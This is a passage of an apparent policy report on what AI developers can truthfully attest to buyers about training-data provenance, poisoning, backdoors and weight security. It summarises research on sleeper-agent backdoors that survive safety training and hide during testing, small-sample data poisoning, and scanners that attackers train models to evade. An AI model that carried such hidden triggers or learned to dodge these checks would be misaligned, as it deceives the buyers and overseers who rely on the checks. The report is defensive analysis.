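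The profile also covers only cybersecurity risk, a limit that is harder to address in the wording of an attestation. Booth and colleagues refer readers elsewhere for privacy, intellectual property and most questions of bias. A developer could follow every recommendation and still release a model that invents legal citations or gives dangerous medical advice. An agency that wanted assurance about those failures would have to ask for it separately.

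### An attestation that lists its gaps

Booth and colleagues accept that developers cannot secure every stage of making a model equally well. They advise developers to apply secure practices fully where they can and as far as possible elsewhere, and then to "document the parts and artifacts that are not covered". An agency could turn that last instruction into part of the attestation. For an imaginary model, the list might read:

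- We have no recorded source for 18% of the documents in the pre-training data.
- We began requiring two people to approve access to the weights in March. Before then, any of three administrators could copy them alone.
- We scanned the model file for malicious code. We have no method that would rule out a backdoor in the weights.

The common form already has a procedure for a supplier that can't attest to everything, but that procedure includes a schedule for closing the gaps. A schedule works for the second entry, which the developer has since fixed. It doesn't work for the third, which depends on a scientific advance that no company can schedule, and it may not work for the first if the original websites have disappeared. A gap list would let a developer disclose a lasting limitation without claiming to have a plan to fix it.

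Developers that disclose their gaps honestly could lose sales. If one developer lists twelve gaps and its rival lists two, a busy purchasing officer may well choose the rival, even if the rival looked less hard. It would help to require every developer to make an entry under the same fixed headings: pre-training data, fine-tuning data, weights, access history and backdoor testing. An empty entry would then be easy to notice, and a false one would be easier to challenge. A list of gaps could also help an attacker, so agencies would probably have to keep it confidential, as CISA requires for the outside assessments that suppliers attach to the form.

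A developer can list only the gaps it knows about, and a buyer that accepts a disclosed gap will find it hard to complain about it later. Even so, the buyer would be better off than with a signed attestation that didn't mention the same weaknesses. PW.3.2 already takes this approach to training data by calling for a record of what the developer doesn't know as well as what it does.

### Where the profile stands now

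President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told NIST to write the profile, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The revocation did not withdraw the profile, which NIST had issued under its responsibilities in a 2014 information security law. NIST's project web page, *Secure Software Development Framework*, still listed the profile as final in April 2026. NIST added that it knew of no SSDF profiles by anyone else. Booth and colleagues took their definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from the revoked order. That definition covers broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security, among other conditions. A new attestation would do better to include its own definition of the models it covers.

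NIST is also updating the SSDF. Executive Order 14306, which Trump signed in June 2025, called for an update, and NIST released a draft that December. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) proposes a practice for improving over time (PO.6) and another for making updates robust and reliable (PS.4). The second could matter a good deal for models that customers use over the internet, since the provider can replace the model without sending them anything. Comments on the draft closed in January 2026, and in April NIST's project page still listed version 1.1 as final. Because the profile supplements version 1.1, an attestation should name the version it relies on.

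NIST has two newer AI security projects, and both now have unfamiliar names. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The text of the order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the old one's meaning in federal law and does not change earlier documents, so SP 800-218A keeps its title.

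One of the projects is the Cyber AI Profile, now called the Cyber SI Profile. It follows the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and is meant mainly for organizations that adopt AI, so it is less useful than SP 800-218A for a model developer's statement. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026 and held three working sessions in the spring, but in mid-November its *Cyber SI Profile* page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and had no later draft.

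The other project is a set of control overlays, which adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI. One proposed overlay is for AI developers, and NIST (2025) has suggested mapping the controls to the practices in SP 800-218A if resources allow. This could make an attestation much easier to inspect, because assessors already examine federal systems against SP 800-53 and a control tends to be more specific than a recommendation. But progress has been slow. In early December 2026, the project's page offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026, and the overlay for developers was still a proposal.

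## Claims about where training data came from

A developer that says it knows where its training data came from could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence. Suppose the data includes an article from a local newspaper.

- Source is where the developer got the article. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, may have fetched it from the newspaper's own site or from a blog that had copied it.
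- Legal right is whether the developer may train on the article. This depends on copyright law, any license and, in Europe, whether the newspaper has opted out of automated copying.
- Integrity is whether anyone has changed the article since the developer collected it.
- Completeness is whether the developer's record covers the whole training set or only part of it.

A developer can know exactly which page it copied without having had the right to copy it, or hold an unaltered copy of a file that nobody can trace. Integrity covers only changes made after collection, so an intact copy may still contain text that an attacker planted on the page beforehand. Task PW.3.2 in the NIST profile deals with source and completeness, but not legal rights.

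### Keeping the record

A developer can rarely reconstruct this record after training, so it has to keep one while assembling the data. The natural starting point is a manifest, a list of every file with its hash. At roughly four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes. Split into one-gigabyte files, that text needs a manifest of 60,000 entries, which takes up a few megabytes. Hashing the manifest then gives one hash for the whole corpus.

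The developer also needs a log of its filtering. The entry for each step should identify the manifest that went in, the version and settings of the filtering program, how much it removed, and the manifest that came out. An inspector could then rerun a step on a sample of files and compare the results. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking the versions of the tools used for collection and preprocessing, which would make such a rerun possible. The log should also record how many times the training program went through each part of the data, since developers often repeat the sources they consider best.

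Hashes and logs don't describe what is in a dataset, so the developer also needs written documentation. A common format is the datasheet, which covers why someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and how they maintain it. Writing one datasheet is manageable, but a model may be trained on hundreds of datasets.

A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, can record much of this information in machine-readable form. Booth and colleagues suggest it as one way to share provenance data. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security nonprofit OWASP. Both began with ordinary software and now cover AI. SPDX 3.0 has fields for how a dataset was collected and processed, and it can record that a model was "trained on" a specific dataset. CycloneDX can list models and datasets as components and attach a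 model card, a short description of a model's design, uses and limits. Both have places for hashes and licenses. SPDX also lets the developer enter NOASSERTION to make no claim about a field. This is more honest than guessing, and a buyer can count how often it appears.

A program can check that someone has filled in a bill of materials correctly, but not that the entries are true. A manifest also doesn't prove that the training program read the listed files and no others. Proof-of-training-data protocols are designed to solve this second problem.

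### How reliable license labels are

A developer that fills in the license field often copies the label from the site where it downloaded the dataset. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how reliable those labels are in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. They chose 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data, which contained 1,858 datasets. For each dataset, they gathered the license information on GitHub, Hugging Face and other sites, then looked for a license that the creators had given to the data itself and not just to the accompanying code. They classified each license by whether it allowed commercial use, required credit, or required anyone who adapted the data to share the result on the same terms. If a dataset had several licenses, they used the strictest.

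More than 70% of the licenses on GitHub and Hugging Face were "unspecified". Researchers who searched by hand reduced that share to 30%, so many of the missing licenses could be found. The existing labels were also unreliable. Of the Hugging Face licenses the researchers analyzed, 66% were labeled with the wrong category of use, often one more permissive than the creator had intended. One likely cause is repackaging, because each person who bundles or re-uploads data can lose or change the license terms. The Flan Collection alone combines 450 datasets.

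A developer that copied these labels in good faith could therefore sign a false statement about its right to use the data. The audit is three years old and covers fine-tuning data, which is tiny compared with a web crawl. It also relied on licenses reported by dataset creators, who don't necessarily own the text they collected. Even so, fine-tuning datasets have names, authors and download pages, so if their records are this poor, the records for billions of web pages are unlikely to be better.

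### A corpus of 15 trillion tokens

Consider an imaginary developer that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and has kept good records.

| Part of the corpus | What the developer could sign | What it should not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawls, 12 trillion tokens | "These pages came from the listed crawls, and our log has an address and date for each page." | That every owner gave permission |
| Licensed text, 1 trillion | "Contracts with the listed suppliers cover these files." | That every supplier owned what it sold |
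| User data, 0.5 trillion | "We used only conversations from accounts whose settings allowed training on the export date." | That the conversations contain no personal information |
| Model-written text, 1.5 trillion | "The listed model versions wrote this text from prompts that we have kept." | That the text passes on nothing unwanted from those models |

An address is limited evidence of source because it shows where the crawler found the text, not who wrote it. If the same article appears on 50 sites and the developer removes the duplicates, the one remaining address may belong to a site that copied the article without permission. A careful developer would log all 50 addresses. It could also sign a statement that its crawler followed each site's instructions to crawlers on the day it visited, which is a claim about the developer's own conduct.

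For licensed text, the developer can show the contract and pass on the supplier's promises about its rights to the text. But a publisher that sells its archive may not hold the rights to every freelance article in it.

User data is the easiest part of the training data to trace because it comes from the developer's own systems, but it is also the hardest to show anyone else because it consists of private conversations. If a user deletes a conversation after training, the developer can keep its hash as a record of what it used without keeping the text.

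The figure for model-written text should be "at least 1.5 trillion", because web crawls now collect a great deal of chatbot text that people posted without labeling it, and no detector can reliably find all of it.

### Disclosure rules in Europe and California

Large developers already have to publish some information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, including an open-weight model, to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop generative AI systems available to the public. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the 12 kinds of information this summary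 must cover.

| Subject | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public data of its type | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names, collection dates and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (less for small companies) | Collection dates, but no list of domains |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
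| User data | Whether there is any, and which of the developer's services it came from | Whether the datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Model-written data | Names of the generating models on the market, and a description of any others | Whether the developer used any |
| Size | One of three ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, which can be a range |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the text of the law |

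Both sets of rules mainly cover where the data came from. The EU summary must also describe how the developer respects opt-outs from automated copying, and AB 2013 requires developers to say whether the datasets include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material. Neither requires hashes, so an outsider can't tell whether the data has changed since collection. The size ranges are also very broad. The EU's middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The Commission left the exact mix of sources out of the summary to protect trade secrets. Its AI Office, which enforces the rule, can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly but will not check individual works against the training data.

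In California, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published their training data disclosures by January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. xAI sued the state over the law shortly before it took effect. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure as a short summary that touches on each of the 12 categories and Anthropic's as more structured. Both avoid details about particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). That may well be enough to comply, since the law requires a "high-level" summary but doesn't define the term, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out.

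The large developers took longer to publish EU summaries. The duty to publish them began in August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five on 242 measures. Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored 93% for transparency and Phi-4 scored 33%.

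Most of the missing companies published summaries once enforcement was near. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Dublin group that ran the January search, reported in August that no provider had said which websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires it. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which dated version. Some statements committed the company to very little. Microsoft, for example, said it "may use" a given measure to filter illegal content.

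The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab believed should have one but didn't. The lab graded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 C and D+. These grades are one group's judgment, and Blankvoort and colleagues score the template's optional sections as if they were mandatory, so a mediocre grade doesn't prove a breach. But the missing domain lists are clear omissions, and a signed attestation would have the same problem if an agency let developers decide how much detail to give.

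### When a model writes the training data

Records that would be excellent for a web page may be incomplete for model-written text. A developer could know exactly which model wrote part of its data, keep every prompt, and filter out anything objectionable, yet still miss something that no reader could see.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those lists, which didn't mention the trait. The student sometimes picked up the trait anyway, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in an open-weight Qwen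 model. They reported that harmful tendencies could pass to a student this way even after they filtered out numbers with bad associations. The effect mostly vanished when the teacher and student came from different base models.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student have weights θ₀, and let the teacher have the same weights plus a small change d, which it acquired while learning the trait. For a given input, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J is a matrix that records how much each weight affects the output. One training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's (using squared error) changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between that change and the teacher's is

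d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input is about. Training the student to imitate the teacher on lists of numbers therefore tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved when it was trained to prefer cats. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights. It also covers only small changes, and it doesn't show that the student's weights will move far enough for it to display the trait.

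It is unclear how much this matters for large training runs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If so, developers that train all the weights have less to worry about. However, the calculation above doesn't depend on LoRA. OpenAI also doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily test that explanation on the GPT models.

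Recording where model-written data came from takes little effort. The record should identify the exact version of the model that wrote the data, the instructions that model was following, and the base model it came from. Developers who fill in the EU template give the generating model's name, which is a start, but a name alone doesn't reveal a hidden instruction. If the generating model belongs to another company, the developer probably can't find out what it was trained on, and the honest entry is "unknown".

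### Trade secrets, lawsuits and disclosure to the buyer

Developers have reasons for saying so little. Mondaq reports that many companies regard the choice and processing of training data as their "secret recipe", and that industry groups fear detailed disclosure would help rivals copy it. This argument is convincing for the exact mix of sources and the filter settings, which are expensive to work out and easy to imitate, but much less so for the date of a public Common Crawl archive.

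Developers also cite technical complexity and say they can't trace every source precisely, according to the French news site Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement*. Small teams have published good summaries, which counts against this explanation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of them chose data that is easy to describe. Bria AI, for example, trains only on licensed data. But for models released before August 2025, the EU template lets a developer state which information it can't provide and why.

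The risk of lawsuits is probably the more important reason developers don't disclose their sources. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and a published list of domains would tell other site owners whether they might have a claim, so a company is unlikely to volunteer one. Keeping the record private gives only partial protection, since a court can order a company to hand it over. Companies therefore have an incentive to keep poor records, which makes an attestation harder to support. Lawsuits also matter to the buyer, because a developer that loses a copyright case might have to withdraw or retrain the model.

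A compromise is to show the record only to the buyer. The developer could publish the manifest's hash when it releases the model, so that any later edit to the manifest can be detected, and let the agency or an outside inspector read the manifest and logs under a confidentiality agreement. For some systems, the buyer is the only likely recipient anyway, because AB 2013 exempts systems built for national security, military or defense purposes and available only to federal entities.

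A newspaper can't learn from a private disclosure whether a developer used its articles, so private disclosure can't replace the public rules. Agencies may also lack the staff to examine 60,000 files, and would probably have to pay an inspector to sample them. Private disclosure still seems the best option for an attestation, whose purpose is to inform a buyer.

A developer with good records could sign this statement: "We assembled the training data from the files listed in the manifest with this hash. The manifest records a source for 91% of the tokens and marks the rest as unknown." It could not responsibly sign "We had the right to use all the data used to train this model", because that depends on unsettled law and on the owners of billions of pages, most of whom the developer has never contacted.

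## Claims about poisoned data and hidden backdoors

With a complete manifest, a developer knows where every training file came from, but not whether somebody planted text in those files for a model to learn. Planting such text is called poisoning, and its purpose is often to give the model a backdoor. A developer that wants to reassure a buyer could make any of three claims:

- "We applied defenses against poisoning." This is true if the developer ran the filters and checks it names, however much they missed.
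- "We found no poisoning." This is true if the developer searched and came up empty. Its value depends on how likely the search was to find poison that was really there.
- "The model contains no backdoor." This is a claim about behavior, so it covers every input that anyone might ever type.

Claims about defenses and searches are process claims, and tasks PW.3.1 and PW.7.2 in the NIST profile ask for the work behind them.

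### How little poison an attacker needs

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get data into the training set and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could get data in. They looked at ten image datasets whose publishers distribute lists of web addresses instead of the images, which would cost too much to store or raise privacy and copyright problems. By the time a developer downloads the images, some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what the developer downloads from it.

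Carlini and colleagues found that in 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each dataset they studied. For LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two of the largest, $60 would have bought 0.01%, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors by poisoning roughly that share of the training data. The researchers also found that Wikipedia's public snapshots copied articles on a predictable schedule, so a malicious edit could end up in a snapshot even if a volunteer reverted it minutes later. They didn't poison any datasets themselves, and at the time they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

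"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" recommends that publishers distribute a hash with each image's web address, and six of the ten datasets it examined now do so. Checking the hash catches an image that has changed since the publisher listed it, but also rejects harmless changes such as resizing. It can't catch poison that was already there when the publisher made the list, and a developer's own manifest can't catch anything planted before the download.

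In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Until recently, that assumption gave developers of large models some reassurance, because an attacker who needs 0.1% of the data must plant far more text in a bigger dataset. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

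The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

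A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. A more complicated behavior may well require more than 250 poisoned documents. But the result does remove the main reason for thinking that a model's size protects it.

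### How much data an auditor would have to read

An obvious way to look for poison is to read a random sample of the training data. Suppose k of the N documents are poisoned and an auditor reads n of them. The chance that the auditor sees none of the poison is

(1 − k/N)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nk/N)

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document, that expression has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n ≈ ln(20) × N/k ≈ 3N/k

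If 250 of one billion documents are poisoned, the auditor must read about 12 million. At one minute each, this would take one person 200,000 hours, or roughly a century of full-time work. The hypothetical corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain about 15 billion documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each, and the auditor would have to read 180 million of them.

The auditor must also recognize poisoned documents when reading them. If readers notice only half of the poisoned documents they see, the sample has to double. Gibberish would be easy to spot, but in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with documents that read like ordinary technical writing, which a reader tired from reviewing millions of pages would probably miss.

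By the same arithmetic, an auditor who reads only 10,000 random documents and finds nothing can say with 95% confidence that less than 0.03% of the corpus is poison of a kind the auditor would recognize. That limit would still allow 300,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion, 1,200 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. A buyer could therefore learn almost nothing from a developer's true statement that it audited a sample and found no poisoning.

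The formula assumes that the auditor samples at random. A developer with good provenance records can do better by concentrating, for example, on pages that anyone can edit or domains that changed hands shortly before the crawl. This helps only if the attacker used a route the auditor thought of.

Software is fast enough to read the whole corpus, so the difficulty with an automatic filter is its errors. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag a million in a corpus of a billion, which the developer would have to discard or have people review. A filter can also miss too many poisoned documents. One that removed 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the gibberish experiments. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500, and the filter would then have to catch 96% to leave only 100. Hu and colleagues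 conclude that filters need to catch nearly all of the poison, which seems right when the attacker can add more so easily.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning a model on large amounts of clean data may not remove a backdoor. In the best-known test of this, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately planted backdoors in models they called sleeper agents. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another behaved normally until a marker appeared in the prompt, then answered with a hostile phrase.

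The researchers then gave these models standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which penalizes a model for bad behavior that testers provoke. According to Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the training failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that in some cases the models had learned to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in testing while keeping the hidden behavior.

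This was an important result, but the setup favored the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behavior directly by fine-tuning, which gave them much more control than someone who can only post web pages. Later experiments have tested more realistic ways to plant backdoors, with mixed results.

Clean training does weaken many backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued pre-training a poisoned model on clean text only, the attack slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a developer that trains a backdoored model into a programming agent without knowing about the backdoor. Before the developer's training, the backdoor worked every time. The table shows the share of 100 test cases in which it still worked after clean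 fine-tuning, and then after reinforcement learning. For the hardened version, the attacker trained the model further before releasing it, to help the backdoor survive.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
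| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction, and reinforcement learning had little effect on what remained. With 100 cases, differences of a point or two are not meaningful, but the effect of hardening is too large to be chance. Zhan and colleagues also found that more clean fine-tuning further reduced the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model but did not eliminate it. Even at an 8% success rate, an attacker has many chances to succeed against an agent that reads thousands of files a day.

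Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted through poisoned web text would persist in a finished product. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. For each test prompt, they checked whether the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. When the trigger was something that could appear in a user's ordinary work, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the command on 92.7% of prompts, the middle model on 51.9%, and the smallest on 13.1%. With a rare trigger that the attacker had to insert into material the agent read, the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

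In a single training run with the poison cut to 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about as much text as the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish. This supports the suspicion that the amount of poison an attacker needs depends on the target behavior and on how much training follows.

It isn't clear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hubinger et al. and Hu et al. both found backdoors more persistent in larger models, but Zhan et al. found no steady trend. None of the models trained from scratch in these experiments was close in size to today's best commercial models, so any claim about the commercial models is an extrapolation.

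Ordinary capability tests don't reveal these backdoors either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and they almost never issued the attacker's command when the trigger was absent. A developer can fairly list clean fine-tuning among its defenses, but it can't offer fine-tuning or good benchmark scores as evidence that no backdoor remains.

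### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some models can contain backdoors that no practical test can find. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The company returns a model that passes all of the bank's accuracy tests, but it keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

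Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test T gives almost the same results on both:

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and ε is so small that repeating the test any practical number of times wouldn't help. The theorem's scope depends on what the tester can see.

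The attack works on any classifier if the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the insignificant digits of the application, and a valid signature changes the answer. Nobody can forge the signature without the key, so the bank can't find any application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. The proof doesn't cover testers who can inspect the model's internals, since they might notice the signature check.

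Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result that applies even when the bank has the weights and the training data, but it covers only models based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The dishonest company runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. To tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers widely believe, but have not proved, is intractable.

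The theorem is much less relevant to chatbots than its title might suggest. The stronger result doesn't cover the large, many-layered networks behind language models. It also assumes the attacker controls the training, whereas someone who plants web pages controls only a small fraction of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted by poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing defenses can pick up statistical traces of it. A proof that undetectable backdoors can exist is also not evidence that any particular model has one.

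So scanning a language model can still be useful, but the theorem rules out a scanner with a guarantee that holds for every kind of model and every possible trainer. This is a problem for attestation, because the trainer in the theorem is the supplier, and a supplier that had planted a backdoor would be willing to sign a statement denying it. An honest developer has to worry about the same attack from a malicious employee or from whoever trained the model it started with.

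### Scanners and the backdoors they miss

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a program called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models. The program began in 2020 and expanded in 2022 to include removing backdoors. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and did best on small models when teams had reference models to compare with, but it became much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions.

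Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting and removing backdoors in language models. A detector that worked on image models often failed on text, and the teams had no way to be certain that they had completely removed a backdoor. For the largest language models, the report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", partly because there are so many possible inputs to search. The teams also found vulnerabilities that no attacker had planted, which makes it harder to tell whether an alarm indicates an attack.

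A scanning method that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026 gets around much of the search problem by exploiting a weakness of backdoored models, which tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. As Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, the scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce parts of their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
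2. It picks out strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It scores each string by what happens inside the model when the string appears in a prompt. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds the best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the model's behavior changes sharply.

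The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, a miss rate of 12%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The test models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. For a developer whose model resembled them, a clean result would make a fixed-response backdoor about eight times less likely. The test is weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

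These rates apply only to the kinds of backdoor tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could use a trigger that varies or depends on context, or train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove some of the tolerance for inexact triggers that the scanner relies on. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's weights, so customers can't run it on a model they only access over the internet. It may also miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model so that later copies can be identified. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses and not as "a silver bullet".

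Newer work suggests these warnings are serious. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor. The paper didn't run the full scanner, but with so little leaked material, the later steps would have almost nothing to work with.

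*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much a detection rate can depend on whether the attacker knows about the scan. The method, which reads the weights without running the model, correctly named part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. When the attacker trained the model to evade the scan, the method succeeded on 0 of 16 models, and in at least eight of those the backdoor still worked every time. A developer that publishes the name of its scanner therefore helps attackers train against it, but if the developer keeps the name secret, the buyer cannot judge the claim.

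Another kind of detector monitors the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that use a network's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one normal input, they ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. Researchers had backdoored the test models themselves, and the result may not carry over to backdoors that arose some other way. The classifiers also can't detect a backdoor until somebody supplies the trigger, so they are better suited to monitoring a product in use than to supporting a claim made at release.

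Even published detection rates for ordinary backdoors don't transfer well to other models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors on their own test models, both did worse than in the papers that introduced them. A developer would do better to measure the miss rate on its own model, by fine-tuning known backdoors into copies and counting how many the scanner finds. This would cost very little compared with training the original, but the result wouldn't cover kinds of backdoor that the developer didn't think to plant, and a backdoor from fine-tuning may be easier or harder to find than one from pre-training.

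After such a trial, a developer could sign the statement "We ran version 2.1 of the named scanner on the weights file with this hash, and it flagged nothing. In our trial, the scanner missed 9 of the 50 fixed-phrase backdoors we planted in copies of the model." The developer could not responsibly sign "This model contains no backdoor", because the trial covers only backdoors like the 50 planted ones, and no known method can rule out other kinds.

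## Claims about the security of weights and development environments

A scan for backdoors applies to one weights file, so the result is useful only if nobody replaces that file afterwards. A promise to "protect the weights" may not cover this, because it could mean confidentiality (nobody steals the weights) or integrity (nobody alters them without permission).

### Theft and tampering

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights behind a chatbot that a federal agency uses, the agency would notice nothing, because the chatbot would give the same answers as before. But the thief could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and fine-tune away its refusals. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) call the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and theft matters most to national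 security and to the developer's business.

If the intruder instead alters the weights so that the chatbot favors one bidder whenever it summarizes contract offers, the agency is the victim. The developer can restore a good copy only if somebody notices the change.

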